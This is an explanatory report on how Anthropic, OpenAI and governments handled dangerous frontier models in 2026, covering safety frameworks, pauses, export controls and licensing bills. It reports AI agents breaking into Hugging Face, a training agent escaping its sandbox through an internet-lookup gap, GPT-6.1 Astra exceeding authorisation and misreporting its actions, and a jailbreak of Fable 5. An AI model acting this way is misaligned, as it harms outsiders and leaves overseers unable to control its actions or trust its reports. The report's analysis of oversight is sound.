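In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models they considered too dangerous or too unreliable to release. Weeks later, they released the same models or newer ones. The companies set their own rules for these decisions and have loosened some of those rules, partly because of competition. Their staff may keep using a model that the public can't.

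### From a threshold to a decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require safeguards or a halt, and what those safeguards are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to sufficiently reducing the risk from a model that reaches a "High" threshold before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

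If Alder had the same policy, it would deal with Larch in roughly this order:

1. Testers give Larch the tools and time that a determined attacker would have, and see whether it can break into well-protected software.
2. If it can, engineers train it to refuse such requests, add filters and monitoring, and isolate it more strictly during development.
3. Other testers try to get around these safeguards.
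4. A committee of Alder's staff recommends a full release, a restricted one or a halt, and the executives decide.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees the decisions. Other developers' policies have a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

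The hardest judgement is whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while an earlier model refused 59%. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including filters and monitors. But the framework has no formula for deciding from a 91.5% refusal rate whether the safeguards are good enough, so two careful companies could make opposite decisions from the same results.

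The tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access only after staff saw these failures, then added new tests and monitoring and later let staff use the model again. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new monitoring caught many more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the ones it missed to be minor.

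### Pledges that companies can rewrite

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reports that an executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

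People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. One participant in an online discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Anthropic called the policy voluntary when it announced the new version, and the old version had always allowed for revisions. But if a company can withdraw a promise to stop when stopping becomes expensive, the promise does little to restrain it.

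OpenAI made its framework more flexible in April 2025. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) describes a new provision that lets the company change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of models adapted for particular uses, but he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

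These exceptions make sense in the two-lab game, because a lab that promises to hold only if its rival does can't be left holding alone. But each company judges for itself whether a competitor has been reckless. If Alder thinks Rowan's safeguards are poor, it can relax its own, and Rowan can then use Alder's decision to justify doing the same.

Law makes the pledges somewhat more binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they can change a framework if they publish the new version and explain why. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, applies to models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Holding a company to its pledges therefore still depends largely on pressure from its staff and customers and on its concern for its reputation.

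### From GPT-2 to Mythos

In the best-known early case, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, in February 2019 but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August, and OpenAI released the original in November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay gave researchers time to study the risks, but OpenAI could not have kept such a model from the public for much longer by acting alone.

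Anthropic had a better reason to worry in April 2026. Its Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. It wanted them to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Alder does something similar when it lets a dozen banks and software firms use Larch.

Anthropic held back Mythos less than two months after dropping its promise to pause. A company can break a pledge or hold back without one, so the wording of a framework is an unreliable guide to what the company will do. Mythos is also the most impressive case of restraint here, because Anthropic could have sold a very useful product while others, such as hospitals and banks, suffered many of the resulting break-ins.

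The restriction only briefly limited what Anthropic sold. By June 12, about nine weeks after the announcement, the company had released two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which then came under a US export-control directive. Nine weeks is enough time for urgent repairs, but it helps much less if the repairs take a year or if customers never install the updates.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the discovery on July 20, 2026, that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards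 on smaller runs.

OpenAI had also begun to worry about Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1 it announced that Astra did meet the threshold, but that the safeguards were sufficient. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model had tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got the model on September 3 and that paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

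The first release came 27 days after the public warning. OpenAI used the time to build safeguards, in line with its framework. It reported that this work brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

The new protections failed within three weeks of the release. On September 20 an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the work was safe, rested on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of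 its most capable models and any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient.

This pause ended on October 1, after 11 days. According to KSL, OpenAI resumed training and internal use but barred frontier models from the internet during training. Customers would have noticed little, because a company can stop training its next model and still sell the ones it has finished. OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the incident (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

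On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model was more persistent than its predecessor but did worse on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that one tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

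OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The table gives the length of each delay.

| What the company held back | Time until it restarted or released something comparable |
|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | 9 months |
| General release of Mythos Preview | About 9 weeks at most, until Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Training of OpenAI's latest models | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest training run | Between 2 and 6 weeks |
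| GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from the public warning to the first release |
| Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed within two months of the planned date |

Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra but did not want such choices left to companies. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. A better score for GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore mean that the model had become more trustworthy or only that it had learned to pass the tests.

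The car comparison also suggests a commercial reason for the decision, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore good evidence that a company will hold back a product with a visible defect, as we would expect from Carlsmith's argument about sellers. It is weaker evidence that a company would hold back a model that serves its buyers well but endangers everyone else.

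### Signs of rivalry

While OpenAI was pausing, its competitors kept releasing models. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon" (Artificial Analysis, November 2026). OpenAI had released Astra, Sol and Luna in September and had planned another Astra model for October.

This pace is consistent with a race, but a company without rivals might also release models quickly if its research was going well. Not all the releases were attempts to build the most capable model. Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third overall and found that as a coding agent it performed about as well as two leading Anthropic models at roughly half the cost per task. Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place three weeks earlier, but Google initially offered it only to selected users. A company bringing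 forward a release or shortening a test after a competitor's launch would be better evidence of rivalry, but companies rarely publish their original schedules.

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's first pause. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which observed of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Anthropic's decision fits Gan's model, in which rivals only partly match one lab's restraint, but it also fits the company's own explanation, since a company with better safeguards would have less reason to pause. METR's later review of Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that explanation, because examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

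At July's rate, the two companies together take in about $1.9 billion a week. Delaying a model puts only a small part of that at risk in the short term, because customers can keep paying for the old one. The larger danger is that customers will move to a competitor. Investors also expect growth. In August both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic has since done so.

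A company that lacks the computing power to serve all its existing customers gives up less by delaying a new model. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a joint pause with rivals. Restraint during such a shortage is weaker evidence of what a company would do with computing power to spare, though it doesn't follow that the safety concerns were insincere.

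Some researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the risks fear that executives will choose profits over safety, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Several thought that executives no longer understood how severe the dangers were. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release safely.

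An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The employees know things that outsiders don't, and some presumably took a risk by talking to a reporter. But two dozen people who chose to talk may not represent companies with thousands of staff, and they were predicting what executives would do. The companies' replies are also mostly about the future, since they consist largely of promises, although Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's cancelled release have already happened. The staff could be right about the next decision even if the companies have described the earlier ones accurately.

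### Withheld from the public, but still in use

Mills also describes a debate about whether to stop releasing new frontier models and reserve them for internal use. This would keep criminals from subscribing to the model and let the developer watch everything it did. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That would be much harder to arrange for millions of customers who had built the model into their own products.

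An internal model can still harm outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that its responsibility begins in training and includes how its own staff use a model.

A developer also gets much of a model's value from using it internally. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Some people suggest that companies could sell products based on such models without giving customers direct access. For example, Alder could keep Larch private and charge banks for finding and repairing flaws in their software. The banks would then depend on Larch's work even though Alder had never released it.

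A company's most valuable internal use of a model may be building the next one. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At that rate, a company that withheld a model for three months could make as much progress during the delay as it would once have made in six. If it used the withheld model for this research, withholding it would protect the public from that model but make a more dangerous one arrive sooner.

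METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public unable to check an important estimate. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

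METR's October review of another part of the same risk report shows why faster progress matters. The report had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, improving them twice as fast will remove that protection sooner, whether or not the company releases them.

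To restrain internal use, a developer would have to limit what the model may do for its own staff, or stop training stronger ones. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and its November rules require a review before any model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company still calls a full safety case for training an aspiration.

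### Decisions that nobody announced

The documented cases are good evidence against the view that competition rules out any restraint, because two leading companies accepted delays and costs while their rivals were releasing models. But none of these cases shows a company permanently giving up a level of capability. It is too early for them to show that, since the oldest of the 2026 decisions is eight months old and the skeptics in the 2023 study were forecasting what people would do by 2100.

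The public record is also incomplete. Executives may have overruled staff who wanted to delay a model, and neither side would have had much reason to tell the public. A company may also have abandoned a dangerous project and kept quiet to avoid giving competitors the idea. Companies choose which decisions to publicise, and announcing that a model is too powerful to release can also advertise it. All the cases from 2026 come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they reveal little about developers that publish less.

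Outsiders may soon learn more about at least one company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their reports would be especially useful if the evaluators counted every model that reached a threshold and recorded what the safety staff recommended, what the executives decided and whether employees could use the model in the meantime.

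## What governments have done so far to restrict AI systems

OpenAI voluntarily gave outside evaluators access. Governments can make such access mandatory, but so far they have mostly required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Few officials have clear legal power to stop a release. The strongest intervention came in June 2026, when the US government used export law to force two of Anthropic's newest models off the market for 18 days.

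### Who can stop a release

A government can make a developer disclose facts about a model or submit it to tests or audits. It can also restrict who may use the model, or order the developer to withdraw it. The table shows which of these powers the main rules provide.

| Rule | Disclosure | Tests or audits | Power to restrict or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, for the most powerful models | Yes, since August 2026 |
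| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developer's own assessments | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Developer's own assessments | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | Independent audits from 2028 | No |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary | No |
| US export controls | No | No | Used in June 2026, on disputed authority |
| China's rules on public AI services | Yes | Yes | Yes |

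The EU's AI Act requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. It adds stricter duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses one. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach this threshold. They must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. Finally, they must protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

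The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, and under Article 93 it can ask a developer to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so the Commission will usually have to act after release, and it can remove the model only from the European market.

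The Act also bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, whichever model a company chooses. In the 2023 survey, AI restricted in this way would still have counted as widely deployed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Any developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the day of deployment and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them for each violation of the law.

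New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that large developers can already register, and that they will have 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the only part of the bill that could have kept a model off the market, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

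Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could report that Alder had ignored its own framework when it released Larch, but might find nothing wrong if Alder had followed a weak framework, even if Larch was dangerous.

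China comes closest to requiring a licence. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules deal largely with political content, and they exempt systems not offered to the public, so a Chinese developer can use a model internally without registering it.

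### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

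Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

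Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, which would mean the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

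In a letter of June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had evaluated Anthropic's models against the same standard as its competitors' and what would persuade it to restore access. The question about equal treatment was reasonable because the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a security blacklist earlier that year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

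The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions in Lutnick's letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- A Commerce Department regulation lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

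The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including American allies. A more basic problem is that people who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers, not the model itself. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

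The government could answer that a foreign laboratory might use Fable 5's replies to train a copy, which would have much the same effect as exporting the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because, under Commerce's own rules, potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

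The government lifted its controls in stages. On June 26 it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, barred (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it lifted all remaining controls on June 30, after a review. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them.

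The episode shows that a government can take a frontier model off the world market in an evening if the model runs on its developer's servers. The government could not have done this to an open-weight model, and its order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models internally. The episode is much weaker evidence that officials will pick the right models to withdraw, because the flaw they acted on may have added little danger.

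### A request to OpenAI

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a model's release. OpenAI planned to begin with 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

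Axios's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on July 9, after testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The limited launch had taken place 13 days earlier. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many" changes to the models after talking to the government. The review therefore seems to have affected the product as well as the release date, though making many changes doesn't show that the model became safer.

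The White House denied having approved anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026). President Trump's executive order of June 2 bars compulsory licensing. In it, he asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). An official later told CBS News that the framework for these previews was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

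OpenAI had good reason to comply anyway, because the same government had just shut down the models of a competitor, Anthropic. But fear may not fully explain its decision, since Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic. Forecasters who gave even odds of a government restricting a release by 2030 could reasonably disagree about whether this case counts.

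In November the Commerce Department took up remote access again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because the rule controls the sale of physical chips, regulators don't have to decide whether using a model over the internet is an export. The rule may slow the training of Chinese models, but it doesn't stop American companies from releasing their own.

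### Investigations under older laws

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which both long predate frontier AI.

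SB 53 might have been harder to use. It counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face exposed five customer datasets and injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the incident.

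The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding other details and answering subpoenas largely with public material. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The company also objected that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

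Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, together they would owe $400,000. A court could instead count, for example, the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The court order California seeks in its lawsuit against OpenAI could matter more than the money. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) emphasises the order. Requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its agents could restrict what it does with models inside the company. A separate lawsuit by nonprofit groups in November seeks a freeze on AI development.

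The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, began its own investigation in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that it then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

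European regulators can use existing privacy law to stop an AI service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. That summer Google delayed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot while it answered questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Both companies temporarily kept a product out of a valuable market, but the regulators were concerned about personal data, not about what a very capable model might do.

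### Do the rules deter anyone?

In the two-lab game, a penalty made both labs hold back if it was larger than the gain from releasing. Suppose a developer has annual sales of $50 billion and a new model would raise them by 10%. Delaying the model by a month would cost it about $400 million. A $1 million fine would be too small to outweigh that, even if the developer were certain to pay it. A European fine of 3% of annual sales would be $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the cost of the delay if the developer thought it had more than about a 28% chance of paying.

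The state laws deter release even less, because they don't penalise a company simply for releasing a dangerous model. A company can comply by publishing its framework, following it and reporting what happens, and it can publish a new framework if the old one becomes inconvenient.

Still, published documents make it easier to hold a company responsible later. Bonta's case depends partly on comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did. A framework that a company must publish and follow gives prosecutors, customers and investors more commitments to compare with the company's conduct. Executives who know this may be more careful about what they promise, which could make companies safer or lead them to promise less.

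The clearest changes in company behaviour in 2026 followed direct government pressure. Anthropic withdrew two models and added a filter, and OpenAI staggered a launch and altered its models. These effects lasted a few weeks. The pressure came from officials using discretion that Anthropic considered unfair. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants it to follow a transparent process set out in law.

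Releases that a company delayed because of SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on systemic risk are much harder to find. The laws have at least produced documents, such as OpenAI's governance framework. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed serious failures in its own tests, and it might have paused without any law. Bonta announced his investigation only in September, after the August pause. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for only 11 months, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four.

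The laws may also have stopped some releases without the public knowing. Illinois's audits could provide better evidence from 2028, particularly if auditors check both whether a company's staff completed the required steps and how often its safety framework changed a decision.

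## Proposed national controls on releasing dangerous models

American officials who want to stop the release of a frontier model still have to rely on laws written for other purposes. Three proposals in Congress would let them do so directly. Other proposals would make developers pay for disasters, halt a release when forecasts of harm rise, or require a developer to argue in detail that its model is safe. Experts will often disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof.

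### Permission before release

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early argument for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is deployed, and models spread quickly. They wanted governments to set and enforce safety standards and to make developers register and report. Enforcement could mean punishing violations or licensing deployment, and perhaps development.

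If Alder needed a licence to release Larch, it would first test the model for dangerous abilities and check whether people could control it, and outside experts would examine the results. The regulator could then allow the release, refuse it, or allow it with safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues thought the last option might be right in many cases. The rules would cover any model that could be dangerous, because nobody knows which models are dangerous until they are tested. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models whose training used more than some very large amount of computing power.

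OpenAI advocated licensing at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The federal government later worried more about overregulation, and American lawmakers mostly turned to published safety frameworks instead of licensing.

### Three proposals in Congress

Licensing proposals returned to Congress in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

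The table adds details of the FRONTIER Act from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The summary describes the version that Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under review | Training with more than 10^26 operations, with closer review for the biggest spenders | A plan to release an advanced model | A plan to release a model or use it internally |
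| Who evaluates it | Private verifiers with a government licence | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| How officials can block it | Emergency order | Refusing approval | Refusing release, or an emergency order |
| Who must prove their case | The government | In effect, the developer | The developer must meet set standards, and the Commerce Secretary decides whether to block |

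The July version of the FRONTIER Act has three levels of duty. Any developer that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish a report on it. A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records at any time and would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

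A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A full written finding would allow a 90-day suspension, renewable only on new evidence. If the developer demanded a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

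Defying an order would bring fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A month of fines for one violation would come to at most $300 million, less than the roughly $400 million that a month's delay cost a developer in the earlier example. Wilful violations would also be crimes, and executives would probably fear prosecution more than fines.

The bill would have made it harder for the Commerce Department to act against Anthropic's Fable 5 as it did in June. The department would have had to find an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and normally to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same software flaws might also have weakened the case for an order, because the bill counts only harm to which a model materially contributes. Officials might still have used export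 law, because the bill rules out other procedures only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk.

The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Suppose testers agree that Larch can break into hospital computers but disagree about whether criminals could get past its safeguards. Alder could release Larch under the July FRONTIER Act unless the Secretary made the case against it, but under the MONITOR Act it would have to wait until it had satisfied the regulator. Licensing will delay many useful products for little gain if most models are safe, but the delay is more likely to be worth it if tests often miss serious dangers.

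Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so Alder could not avoid review by keeping Larch to itself. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve, or what goes into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. They conclude that these powers would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. They also report that Trahan's revision addresses the same concern by adding AI that improves itself to the bill's list of catastrophic risks.

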